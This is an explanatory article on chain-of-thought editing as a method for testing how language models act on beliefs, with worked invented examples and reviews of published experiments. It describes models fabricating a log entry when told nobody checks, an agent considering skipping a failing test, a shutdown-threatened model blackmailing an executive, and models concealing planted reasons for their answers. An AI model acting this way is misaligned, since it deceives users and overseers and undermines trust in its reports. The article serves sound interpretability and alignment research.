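# Editing a language model's chain of thought to test how it would act on different beliefs

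## What does it mean to edit a model's reasoning?

Chain-of-thought editing is a method for testing how a language model's behaviour depends on what it believes. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. A researcher can stop such a model partway through, change a sentence so that it states a different fact, and let the model carry on. If the model then acts differently, the changed sentence probably had something to do with it. The attraction is that the researcher can ask how the model would act if it believed something else without retraining it. (The main alternative, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on generated documents that treat the new claim as true.)

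"Chain-of-thought surgery" is an informal name for editing a model's reasoning, and papers use several other names for slightly different operations. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a snippet at the start of the reasoning and call this thought injection. *RFEval* (2026) uses the name "counterfactual reasoning intervention", and its instructions for writing the inserted passage specify a confident tone, no hint of an error, and no statement of the final answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) mainly uses resampling, which means cutting a chain of thought at some point and generating the rest many times. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the term "interventions" for changes that range from inserting one irrelevant step to replacing the whole chain. The word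 "edit" covers any insertion, replacement or removal of text before the model generates the rest.

### How a model continues text it did not write

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

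$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

At step $t$ the model has nothing to go on except the earlier tokens and its weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

A conversation with a chatbot is one long text, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it responds, and further markers usually separate that chain of thought from the answer. The chain of thought is made of tokens like the rest of the text. Once the model has written that a total is 42, it computes every later token from a text that includes that 42, so one written step can build on another.

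Suppose a researcher writes the first forty tokens of the model's turn. The formula has no term for who wrote them, so the model computes token 41 in the usual way. Text placed like this is called a prefill. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its older Claude models, gives an example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and the developer starts the reply with a sentence that ends "it would be green because". The model then has to give a reason for choosing green, although it never made that choice. Hao and colleagues use prefills inside the reasoning section.

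The model may be able to detect the substitution, because it can in effect recognize that it was unlikely to have written a passage. Whether models use this information is an empirical question.

Researchers also need to be able to write into the model's reasoning section, which not every model allows. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that prefilling the model's message now returns an error. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning only in encrypted form, which the company's *Preserved thinking* describes as protection against people who would train rival models on it. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because they lacked access, and used DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, whose weights anyone can download. Napa and colleagues also had to leave out the proprietary frontier models, which they suspect would be the best at noticing edits.

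### One edited sentence

Here is an invented case. A company has a model fill in the monthly safety report for a warehouse. The log has no fire-door check for 14 March. The folder that the model reads also holds an email from Dana, the compliance officer, who writes that she will go through the report on Friday. The model reasons:

> The form requires a fire-door entry for every day, but the log has nothing for the 14th. The entries on either side are both "pass", so I could put "pass" here too. Dana will check this against the log. I'll leave the 14th blank and note that the record is missing.

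A researcher wonders whether the model is honest here only because Dana will check. She cuts the chain of thought after its second sentence, writes a new third sentence, throws away the rest and lets the model continue:

> The form requires a fire-door entry for every day, but the log has nothing for the 14th. The entries on either side are both "pass", so I could put "pass" here too. **Nobody will check this against the log.** The door was fine all month, so "pass" is a reasonable entry.

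The last sentence is the continuation, which is everything the model generates after the edited text, including its final answer or action. On another run from the same point, the model might write that a missing record is missing no matter who looks at it, and leave the field blank. Each continuation is a random draw, so the researcher needs many of them, with and without the edit. She also needs control edits, which change the wording at the same place but not the belief being tested. She compares $P(\text{fill in} \mid q,c,s)$ with $P(\text{fill in} \mid q,c,s')$, where $q$ is the prompt, $c$ is the reasoning before the cut, and $s$ and $s'$ are the old and new sentences.

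### What a change in behaviour could mean

Suppose the model makes up the entry in 2% of runs with the original sentence and 40% with the new one. The researcher might report any of these:

- After text stating that nobody will check, this model often makes up the entry.
- If this model believed that nobody would check, it would often make up the entry.
- In a warehouse where nobody checks, this model would often make up the entry.

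The experiment tests only the claim about text. To support the claim about belief, the researcher has to assume that the model accepted the sentence as true, but the sentence could have an effect in other ways. People write "Nobody will check this" straight after "I could put 'pass' here too" when they are talking themselves into something. A model that has learned from human writing may continue towards the made-up entry because the passage now reads like the lead-up to one, even if the model has no settled view about what Dana does on Friday. If the edit changes nothing, the model may have disregarded the sentence, so the researcher can't conclude that oversight makes no difference to it.

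The claim about the warehouse needs a further assumption, because a model can be in a world where nobody checks without realising it. If the state of the world matters only by way of this one belief, then

$$P(\text{fill in}\mid \text{world})=\sum_{b}P(b\mid \text{world})\,P(\text{fill in}\mid b)$$

where $b$ runs over "believes somebody checks" and "believes nobody checks". Take the invented rates at face value as the effects of belief, and suppose that in the unchecked warehouse the model works out that nobody is checking in one run out of ten. It would then make up the entry in $0.1\times 0.40+0.9\times 0.02$, or about 6%, of runs. An edit can at best estimate the 40%. It gives no information about the one in ten, and for anyone trying to predict how the model will behave in use, that number matters as much.

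The edit changed the reasoning but not the prompt, so the model is now continuing a text that contains both Dana's emailed promise to read the report and a later statement that nobody will. The model might act on the later statement, return to the email and correct itself, or treat the contradiction as a sign that something odd is going on. In each case the experiment measures how the model handles a contradiction, which could be quite different from how it would act if everything it had read indicated that nobody would check. The researcher can delete the email, but then she has changed two things at once. She can avoid the problem by picking a claim on which the prompt offers no evidence either way, though the most interesting beliefs are often ones the prompt does bear on.

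### What counts as believing

A workable definition is that a model believes a claim if it is consistently disposed to reason and act as if the claim were true. This is close to the dispositional account of belief in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) summarizes as being disposed to act as though the claim is true. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) tentatively proposes a similar test for both humans and machines that covers reasoning as well as action.

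The word "consistently" matters because a model, like a person, can say something without believing it. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel describes this as a momentary judgment that differs from a dispositional belief. A sentence in a chain of thought looks more like the momentary judgment.

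An old objection to dispositional accounts of belief is that the same belief leads to different behaviour in people who want different things. Somebody who expects rain but likes getting wet, for example, leaves the umbrella at home. Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, accounts for this by defining belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. This matters for editing experiments because a model that cares about accurate records will leave the 14th blank whether or not it thinks Dana is checking, so the null result won't show whether the edit changed its belief. It would help to also ask the model, after the edit, how likely it is that anyone will check the report, or to give it another decision that depends on the same fact.

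Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They treat the model's degree of belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, infer it from some of the model's responses, and check whether it predicts the others. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assume

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

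where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A stronger belief always makes the action more likely, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set where the model switches and how sharply. They put 16 different prompts to each model about each case in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For highly capable models, predictions from the single number put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. That is decent evidence that "belief" in the working sense is a useful notion for capable models, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown.

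The same paper also has some evidence that written reasoning can change a model's belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about a case, then sampled several probability estimates from each passage. About half the variation in the estimates for a given case was due to which passage the model was continuing from. So it makes sense to distinguish what one running instance believes from what the model believes in general, and an edit acts on the instance. However, the models wrote all of these passages themselves, and a sentence written by a researcher may not influence a model as much.

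Some researchers hold a representational account of belief, on which matching behaviour is not enough and believing a claim requires an internal representation of it that plays the right role in thinking. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests both behaviour and representation. The paper checks whether a model uses a claim in loosely related tasks, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations resemble those for claims it takes to be true. One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Given a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Llama 3.3 70B generally used such claims in practical jobs like writing code for a smart oven. It often dropped them when told to answer from first principles or when a second model argued against them. So a model can apparently act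 on a claim throughout a task without believing it by this stricter standard. Editing the reasoning, like adding a system prompt, leaves the weights unchanged, and it would be surprising if a single inserted sentence produced a deeper belief than the best of twenty carefully written prompts.

### How an edit differs from a prompt

The researcher could instead have written "nobody checks these reports" in the prompt, which is easier and works on closed models. The main difference is that a statement in the prompt appears to come from somebody else, so the model can doubt it, or follow it as an instruction without believing it. Hao and colleagues tried the same hint, to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list, in three places. When the hint was in the user's message, the model reasoned that the user wanted Lincoln excluded. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to what "the assistant's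 think section" mentioned. The model wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" as its own decision only when the hint was in its reasoning. This was a small case study of how the models framed the hint, so it doesn't show which placement changes behaviour most.

Changing the prompt can also alter every step of the reasoning, because the model reads the prompt first. A researcher who edits the reasoning instead keeps everything before the edit the same and changes one sentence at the point where the decision seems to depend on it.

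A prompt can give the model a reason for a belief, which a one-sentence edit can't. If Dana's email said that she was on leave until April and that nobody was covering for her, the model could work out that the report would go unread. Rewriting the email is the better experiment for predicting how the model would act in the unchecked warehouse, while the one-sentence edit is more useful for finding out whether the line about Dana made any difference in the original reasoning.

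## How is an editing experiment run and measured?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a model that can change files and run programs, to speed up a function that adds up invoices. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The new version is faster but breaks a test, and the agent's reasoning reaches this point:

> The new version is about three times faster. One of the rounding tests fails now, though. I could come back to that or mark the test as skipped.

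A researcher suspects that the agent would be more likely to tell the user about the broken test if it believed that people relied on the code. The prompt contains no evidence about who uses the code, so she can insert "Real customers depend on this code." without contradicting anything the agent has read. She measures whether the agent's final message mentions the broken test.

### The procedure

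1. Run the model on the prompt many times and save each chain of thought with its outcome. The behaviour should vary from run to run. If the agent already tells the user 99% of the time, an edit can raise the rate by one point at most.
2. Choose a position in a saved chain of thought and cut there. The researcher might pick the point just before the agent settles on a plan, or a random sentence, or a sentence that seemed influential in earlier resampling.
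3. Insert a sentence at the cut, replace the sentence that stood there, or remove it. Join the prompt, the kept reasoning and any new sentence into one text, and leave the reasoning section open so that the model carries on thinking.
4. Sample many continuations, each running to the final answer or action. Use the same settings in every arm of the experiment, an arm being the set of continuations that start from one version of the text.
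5. Score each continuation for the behaviour, by a fixed rule or with a second model as judge.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a control edit and compare the rates.

For the first step, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems, then chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Effects are easier to see on such problems, but the results then describe borderline cases, where one sentence can most easily change the outcome. Researchers also sometimes choose traces by how they ended. *Thought Branches* started from 20 chains of thought per model in which the model, facing shutdown, blackmailed an executive. Because such traces are selected for their endings, those endings can't serve as a baseline, and the researcher has to sample new continuations for the unedited version too.

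Forcing the model to answer right after the edited sentence in step 4 would save computation, but it can miss effects that depend on later reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues tried this and give an example. They asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, so the model first worked toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its thirteenth sentence the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and full continuations from after that sentence were right much more often than continuations from just before it. Forced answers don't show this improvement, because the model has decided on the conversion but hasn't done it yet. Forcing the coding agent to reply would similarly cut out any reasoning by which a belief about customers might lead it to own up.

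The coding agent has already changed files by the time of the cut, so the researcher has to restore them to their state at the cut before every continuation. Otherwise, later runs start with files that earlier runs changed.

Scoring adds its own errors. If the judge wrongly reports the behaviour in a fraction $f$ of the runs without it, and misses it in a fraction $g$ of the runs with it, a true rate $p$ shows up as

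$$p_{\text{measured}} = f + (1-f-g)\,p$$

When the judge's error rates $f$ and $g$ are the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect times $1-f-g$. Error rates of 5% and 10% would shrink a 16-point effect to 13.6 points. If the judge also reads the chain of thought, its error rates may differ between arms, because a line about real customers could lead it to rate the final message as more forthcoming. The judge should therefore read only the final message.

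### What the controls rule out

The effect of the edit is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour}\mid q,c,s_{\text{belief}})-P(\text{behaviour}\mid q,c,s_{\text{control}})$$

$q$ is the prompt and $c$ is the reasoning before the cut, also called the prefix. For the coding agent, the control sentence might be "Type hints appear throughout this code." Any inserted sentence interrupts what the model was about to write and may read oddly there. This applies to both the control sentence and the sentence being tested, so the difference between the arms should mostly exclude these effects.

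The researcher also runs an unedited arm, with nothing added at the cut. If the model behaves differently in the control arm than in the unedited arm, merely inserting a sentence changes its behaviour, and she should be wary of how well the control matches the edit.

A neutral control doesn't show which feature of the edit mattered. The word "customers" may make the agent more conscientious whether or not it believes that anyone depends on the code. The researcher can test this by inserting "The table of customers has fourteen columns." She can also insert the opposite belief, "Only the test suite ever runs this code," which should lower the rate. If the sentence about customers and its opposite both raise it, any remark about who uses the code probably makes the agent take more care. It also helps to score something that the belief shouldn't affect, such as whether the new function returns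 correct totals. An edit that changes this too has probably disrupted the reasoning in general.

None of these controls fully rules out that the model is continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a line about real customers is followed by a confession and a line about unused code by indifference.

Removing a sentence calls for a different control. The researcher resamples from just before the sentence in one arm and from just after it in the other, so that the arms differ only in whether the sentence is there. But the model may write the same thing again a few lines later, so *Thought Branches* also computes a version of its measure using only continuations in which nothing similar reappears. This gets closer to the effect of the idea being absent, but it introduces a selection problem. The continuations in which the agent never mentions customers again may be the ones in which it was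 rushing to finish anyway, and rushing could itself affect whether it reports a broken test.

### Two paths from prompt to action

The causal assumptions can be drawn as a graph with three points: the prompt, the text of the chain of thought, and the action. An arrow runs from the prompt to the text because the model writes its reasoning in response to the prompt. A second arrow runs from the text to the action. A third runs directly from the prompt to the action because the model can still read the prompt when it writes its final message, and can use information from it that isn't in the reasoning.

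An edit changes the text by hand, overriding whatever would have led the model to write something else at that position. The edit then affects the action through the second arrow, often by way of later sentences. It leaves the third arrow unchanged.

Suppose the prompt had included a folder named "billing-live". The agent might have inferred from the name that the code was in use without writing this down. The belief would then have influenced the agent in every arm, so the sentence about customers would have added little. The researcher would measure a small $\Delta$ even though the belief strongly affected the behaviour. A large effect is therefore evidence that the text path matters, but a small effect does not rule out a belief that influences behaviour without appearing in the text.

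An experiment in *Thought Branches* separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the prompt by keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt. The original prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. The experiment used 40 questions on which the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question, the researchers took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied its first sentences under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this for every possible number of copied sentences.

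Write $h$ for the prompt with the hint and $0$ for the prompt without it, and $C_h$ and $C_0$ for the reasoning that the model writes under each. The total effect of the hint on an answer $a$ then splits in two:

$$P(a\mid h,C_h)-P(a\mid 0,C_0)=\underbrace{P(a\mid h,C_h)-P(a\mid 0,C_h)}_{\text{around the text}}+\underbrace{P(a\mid 0,C_h)-P(a\mid 0,C_0)}_{\text{through the text}}$$

Copying the reasoning measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the text. In this experiment, the rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was copied. Text can therefore carry the influence of a fact that never appears in it, and a researcher who edits one sentence may leave the same influence in dozens of others.

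### How certain is the result?

The researcher samples 200 continuations per arm. The agent tells the user about the broken test in 60% of the unedited continuations, 61% of those with the control sentence and 77% of those with the sentence about customers. The effect is 77 − 61 = 16 points. With $n$ continuations in each arm, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times 0.23}{200}+\frac{0.61\times 0.39}{200}}\approx 0.046$$

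The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 7 to 25 points. The edit very probably had an effect at this point in this chain of thought, but the effect could be modest or large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many continuations.

The interval for the one-point gap between the control and unedited arms runs from about −9 to 11 points. So inserting a sentence may itself change the result, though it is unlikely to do so by much more than 10 points in either direction.

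All these intervals concern a single prefix. The software draws each continuation separately, so the 200 draws are independent given that prefix, and the formula is correct. But the researcher presumably wants to know about the agent's behaviour in general, and the draws aren't independent samples of that because they all share the same opening. In this one, the agent has already suggested skipping the test. In another, it might have begun by resolving to report every problem, and the sentence about customers would then add little. Even 200 continuations of one prefix therefore reveal little about how the edit would work in other prefixes.

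Suppose the true effect varies between prefixes with standard deviation $\tau$, and the researcher uses $k$ prefixes with $m$ continuations of each per arm. Then, roughly,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{p_e(1-p_e)+p_c(1-p_c)}{km}$$

where $p_e$ and $p_c$ are the rates in the edited and control arms. Extra continuations of the same prefixes shrink only the second term. Here is what happens to the interval around 16 points if $\tau$ is 20 points and each arm has 200 continuations in total:

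| Prefixes | Continuations of each, per arm | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −24 to 56 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 to 29 |
| 200 | 1 | 7 to 25 |

With one prefix, the researcher couldn't estimate $\tau$, so she couldn't compute the correct interval and might report 7 to 25 by mistake. With twenty prefixes, she can calculate the effect for each one and compute the interval from the spread of those twenty effects, without assuming anything about $\tau$. For a fixed number of continuations, it is usually better to have many prefixes and few continuations of each.

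A researcher should write several belief sentences and several control sentences, because any single pair differs in many small ways that averaging over more continuations won't remove. She should also choose the wordings, the positions and the outcome to measure in advance. If she tries thirty positions and reports the one with the largest effect, she will overstate that effect, because it is partly due to chance. Testing that position again on fresh continuations fixes this.

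### Finding the sentences that matter

To choose a good place to edit, experimenters need some idea of which sentences in the original reasoning affect the outcome. Bogdan and colleagues propose a measure of this effect called counterfactual importance. They computed it for 20 chains of thought, averaging 144 sentences each, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model.

For each sentence $S_i$ they compare 100 continuations that keep the sentence with 100 that restart just before it, so that the model writes some new sentence $T_i$ in its place. Each set gives a distribution over final answers. To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart:

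$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

They then throw out every continuation whose new sentence means much the same as the original. With $A_{S_i}$ for the final answer when the model keeps $S_i$, $A'_{S_i}$ for the final answer when it writes $T_i$, and $\not\approx$ for "differs in meaning from", the measure is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

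They discard paraphrases because a paraphrase keeps the original sentence's idea and so hides the effect of removing it. In an example with invented numbers, the original sentence is "I should mention the failing test." and the agent tells the user in 70% of continuations that keep it. The agent then rewrites the sentence in 100 runs. In 90 of them it produces a paraphrase, and it still tells the user in 70% of those. In the other ten, it writes something different and tells the user in only two. Over all 100 runs the rate is 65%, so the sentence appears to make a difference of 5 percentage points, with a divergence of 0.006. In the ten runs without the idea, the rate is 20% and the divergence is 0.53.

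The drawback is that the estimate rests on only ten runs. Two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Noise also pushes divergence upwards, because divergence can't be negative. For a yes-or-no outcome, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01 with 100 runs on each side, and about 0.055 when one side has only ten. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten differing sentences.

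The test for "differs in meaning" is also rough. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This threshold was chosen because it was the median similarity among the paper's pairs of original and rewritten sentences, so about half of all pairs count as different by construction. The test may be good enough for maths, but it could fail badly for beliefs, because "real customers depend on this code" and "no real customers depend on this code" share almost all their words and may well get similar vectors. A judge that checks whether the sentence still asserts the belief would be safer.

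Their main finding is that sentences that make a plan or express doubt, including backtracking, have more counterfactual importance than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation. With forced answers, calculations had looked the most important. The finding also held in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Attention is the mechanism by which later tokens draw on earlier ones. In another test, they blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how much each later sentence changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains of thought, but at only 0.20 on average. They consider this substantial given the noise and the differences between the methods, but the agreement is still fairly weak, and someone using one method would sometimes pick different sentences from someone using the other.

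"Real customers depend on this code" is more like a recalled fact than a plan. If the pattern from maths carries over to decisions, and it may not, editing a belief will often have less effect than editing a plan. Replacing "I could mark the test as skipped" with "I'll report the failure" would probably change the outcome more than any remark about customers. But that edit would come close to writing the answer for the agent, and would reveal very little about its beliefs.

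Counterfactual importance compares a sentence with whatever else the model happened to write there, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one belief and can't replace the edit itself. It also doesn't show the direction of the change. A rise from 61% to 77% and a fall from 77% to 61% both produce a divergence of about 0.06. For yes-or-no outcomes, the plain difference in rates is more informative, and *Thought Branches* uses it when a model decides whether to interview a job applicant.

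Bogdan and colleagues also adapt the measure to effects on later sentences. They take the probability that a given sentence appears later when $S_i$ is present and subtract the probability when the model has written something different. In a problem about counting the digits printed in a book, a sentence about planning to count the 4s in the units place made "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely to appear. If the researcher finds that the sentence about customers makes "I should tell the user" more common later, and that the runs with that later sentence are the ones in which the agent reports the broken test, she has some evidence of how her edit led to the action.

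### Who can run the experiment

With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the researcher controls the entire text that the model continues. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, and according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, their reasoning appears on a separate channel named "analysis". The guide tells developers to drop this reasoning once the model has given a final answer and a new turn begins, but to keep it while the model is still calling tools. Following this guidance would therefore remove an edit to the reasoning behind an earlier answer before the model could read it.

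The large closed providers offer much less. Developers using Claude can get only its encrypted reasoning and a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. They have to return the latest turn's reasoning exactly as they received it, and if the provider left its text blank, the API ignores anything they add there. Claude models from 4.6 onward reject prefills, and earlier ones reject them while thinking is on.

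Keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt, as in the experiment with the professor's hint, doesn't get around this. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic returns an error to any account that changes the system prompt, tools or messages that come before earlier reasoning. A developer can have the affected reasoning dropped so the request goes through, but then the model no longer sees the text the experiment is about. On several other recent models, the rule applies only to accounts opened since the end of August 2026.

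The other two companies have similar arrangements. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company doesn't expose the raw tokens but provides a summary to read and encrypted reasoning to send back. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature on every step of thought, with an optional summary. Google's *Thinking* warns that omitting required signatures causes an error, even at the lowest thinking level.

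Older Claude models allow a partial workaround. With thinking off, a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 still accepts a prefilled reply, so a researcher can ask it to reason in the visible reply and then edit that reasoning. It is uncertain whether the model treats this reasoning like the kind it was trained to produce. The workaround is also unlikely to last, since newer Claude models reject the prefill and, as Anthropic notes, several of them might refuse a request to put their internal reasoning in the reply. The companies' own staff presumably face none of these restrictions, but outside researchers mostly have to use open-weight models and hope that the results carry over to closed models.

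## Does the model act on reasoning that was put in its place?

Editing a belief in the reasoning is informative only if the model uses that reasoning. Researchers began testing this before companies trained models specifically to reason at length. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues took a chatbot with 175 billion weights, started its reply with "Let's think step by step", and let it write its reasoning, which averaged four sentences. Then they asked for its answer. The multiple-choice questions came from eight collections, including grade-school science and algebra word problems.

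Their main worry was post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. They changed the reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. If the answer was the same as with the full reasoning, the missing sentences had made no difference to it.
- They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and let the chatbot continue from there.
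- They had a model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the chatbot was hiding useful information in its choice of words.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the chatbot only needed more tokens in which to compute.

Paraphrasing barely changed the chatbot's accuracy, and dots didn't improve it, so the content of the reasoning seemed to be what helped. How much it helped depended on the questions. For truncation and mistakes, Lanham and colleagues calculated roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over positions. On the algebra problems, this was 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for mistakes. On the easiest science questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07, so an edit would rarely have changed the answer.

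These results are now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and have room to catch a mistake. That also makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, put wrong numbers into worked additions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and let the model carry on. They labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in only 3%. In the rest it reached the right answer without admitting that anything was wrong, for instance by adding an unnecessary step that cancelled the error. The final answer stayed the same in 97% of the continuations, which on the 2023 measure would make the reasoning look almost entirely post hoc. But a model that writes "wait" and fixes a number has clearly responded to the text. (Kang and colleagues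 warn that some corrections could still be a way of getting back to an answer the model already had.)

### Planted instructions

Hao and colleagues, who insert a snippet at the start of the reasoning, found some of the largest effects. They chose 50 requests for lists of five in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The snippet contained an instruction to leave that item out and a reason, which was either mild, such as that fringe groups had misused Einstein's name, or hostile, that the model hated humans. They ran each request 100 times per condition, then asked the model why the item was missing.

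| Model | Item listed, no snippet | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, mild reason | Hostile reason disclosed | Mild reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The experiment compared edited runs with unedited ones, not with runs given a neutral snippet, but a neutral snippet seems unlikely to have removed Einstein from nine lists in ten. A more serious limitation for studying beliefs is that every snippet contained a decision, such as "I must avoid Einstein", so the model had nothing left to work out. A snippet containing only the claim that Einstein's main results had turned out to be wrong would have tested whether the model acts on a belief.

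A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Most replies gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The models could apparently still read the snippet, since one reply that did disclose it described an emotionally charged instruction in its private thinking. As a check on the method, Hao and colleagues also planted true reasons for leaving out items that didn't belong, such as the fact that Newton lived in the wrong century. The models gave those reasons more than 95% of the time, which confirms that the judge can recognise a disclosure. But this is weak evidence that models normally report what influenced them, because a model would probably say the same about Newton without any snippet.

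Hao and colleagues also seem to have asked the question after every run with a snippet, including runs in which the model kept the item on its list. A model that mentioned Einstein has no omission to explain, so the disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This can't explain Qwen3-8B's 1% rate, because that model nearly always left the item out.

Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence of the planted reasoning. Just before Qwen3-8B began its explanation, they measured how far its internal activations pointed in a direction associated with sycophancy. The average was +0.25 when the model went on to give an unrelated reason, −0.29 when it disclosed the planted one, and −0.26 in unedited runs. This early difference fits concealment, but it also fits a model that answers "why?" with whatever explanation the user is likely to find acceptable.

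To find out whether an edit worked, a researcher has to compare how often the model takes the action with and without the edit, rather than ask the model why it acted. A coding agent asked why it reported a broken test may cite good engineering practice even when an inserted sentence about customers made the difference.

### Reasoning from a different decision

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced whole stretches of reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b play a simple game on a grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. Before each move, the model saw the grid, reasoned about it, and chose up, down, left or right. The researchers then took the prompt from one decision and attached the model's reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. For example, the prompt might show the agent beside the key while the reasoning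 described it near the door. They made the model choose its move immediately after the borrowed reasoning.

Given the first 90% of the borrowed reasoning, the model made the move that this reasoning had originally led to in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs of prompt and reasoning, compared with 98.5% when the two matched. The model therefore usually followed the reasoning rather than the grid in the prompt, though the grid still had a noticeable effect. In a further test, explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

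The reasoning has often named its move well before the 90% point, so the model could simply be copying it. A cut at 10% should avoid this, because early reasoning mostly describes the grid. Even with that cut, the borrowed reasoning's move had an average probability of about 0.6 or more. This is oddly high, because in a separate analysis of unedited decisions, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning. Perhaps the mismatched pairs included many moves that the model favours from the start, such as going right.

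Forcing the move also kept the model from rechecking the grid. When Kang and colleagues let the same model keep reasoning, it usually corrected the errors they had inserted. If Okcu and colleagues had also let it continue, the 68.9% might well have been much lower.

Some of their other observations suggest that editing individual facts, which they didn't try, might have had less effect than replacing the reasoning. At points throughout 46 decisions, they asked the model about six facts: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In three other decisions, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported that the wall was there. The questions were separate from the decisions,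 so the model may have worked out facts to answer them that it hadn't used when choosing a move. Still, most changes in its preferred move evidently didn't come from getting one of these facts right or wrong.

### Predicting which answer the edit should produce

One of the algebra problems from 2023 shows why a changed answer can be ambiguous. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the chatbot calculated 6%. But 6% wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues would have counted this as a changed answer, just as they would have if the mistake had merely confused the chatbot.

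In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use a stricter criterion, which they call flip-to-target. They construct each edit so that a specific new answer follows from it, and count a success only if the model gives that answer. Suppose a prompt states that Ana's teacher is Ben, Ben's teacher is Cleo and Dev's teacher is Eli, then asks who taught Ana's teacher. The model writes "Ben" as its first step and answers "Cleo". If a researcher changes the first step to "Dev", a model that uses the step should answer "Eli", while a model that is confused by the edit could answer anything.

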